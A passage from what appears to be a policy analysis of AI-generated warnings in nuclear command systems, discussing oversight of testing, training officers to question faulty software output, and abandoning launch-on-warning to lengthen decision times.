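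The memo proposes that Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office run the programme. They know the work best, but Strategic Command also wants the tools, so an outside body should probably be able to see the results and stop deployment. The Pentagon would be hard to persuade, because its "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 treats adoption as a race. The tests would also share a weakness of wargames, since the operators would know that nobody would die.

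### Training people to question the output

Warning officers could use Tao's idea of training with simulated failures. They could practise with software that usually gives correct warnings but sometimes reports an attack that isn't happening, fails to report one that is, or gives the right answer for a bad reason.

The danger is that someone misses an attack or loses time checking a true report. That risk seems worth taking with warning officers, since other officers and sensors can still correct them. Commanders are more likely to object if the habit spreads to launch crews. An officer who remembers what happened to Major Hering may also hesitate to tell a general that the new software is wrong, even if the training manual recommends it.

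### Longer decision times

Questioning a machine and comparing two sensors both take time, so most of these safeguards would do little for a president with seven minutes to decide. The alternative is to stop planning for launch on warning, which Kimball recommends as a way to reduce miscalculation. One expert at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that delay itself is useful because it lets governments talk before they act.

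Of all the proposals, this one has the largest military cost, especially for a state with few weapons that could survive a first strike.

Su and colleagues hoped that shared worry about acting on AI-generated warnings might persuade states to reconsider launch on warning, but found that states seemed to be growing more committed to it. The NPT drafts suggest the same, since the revision that removed the language on human control also removed a call for the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and asked the nuclear states only to "explore voluntary measures".

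A president could make this change without a treaty by privately deciding to wait out an attack. The United States would then be less likely to start a war by mistake, even if Russia never learned of the decision. But the officers briefing the president would still have a deadline on their screens and, unless told of the decision, would keep asking for an answer before that deadline.
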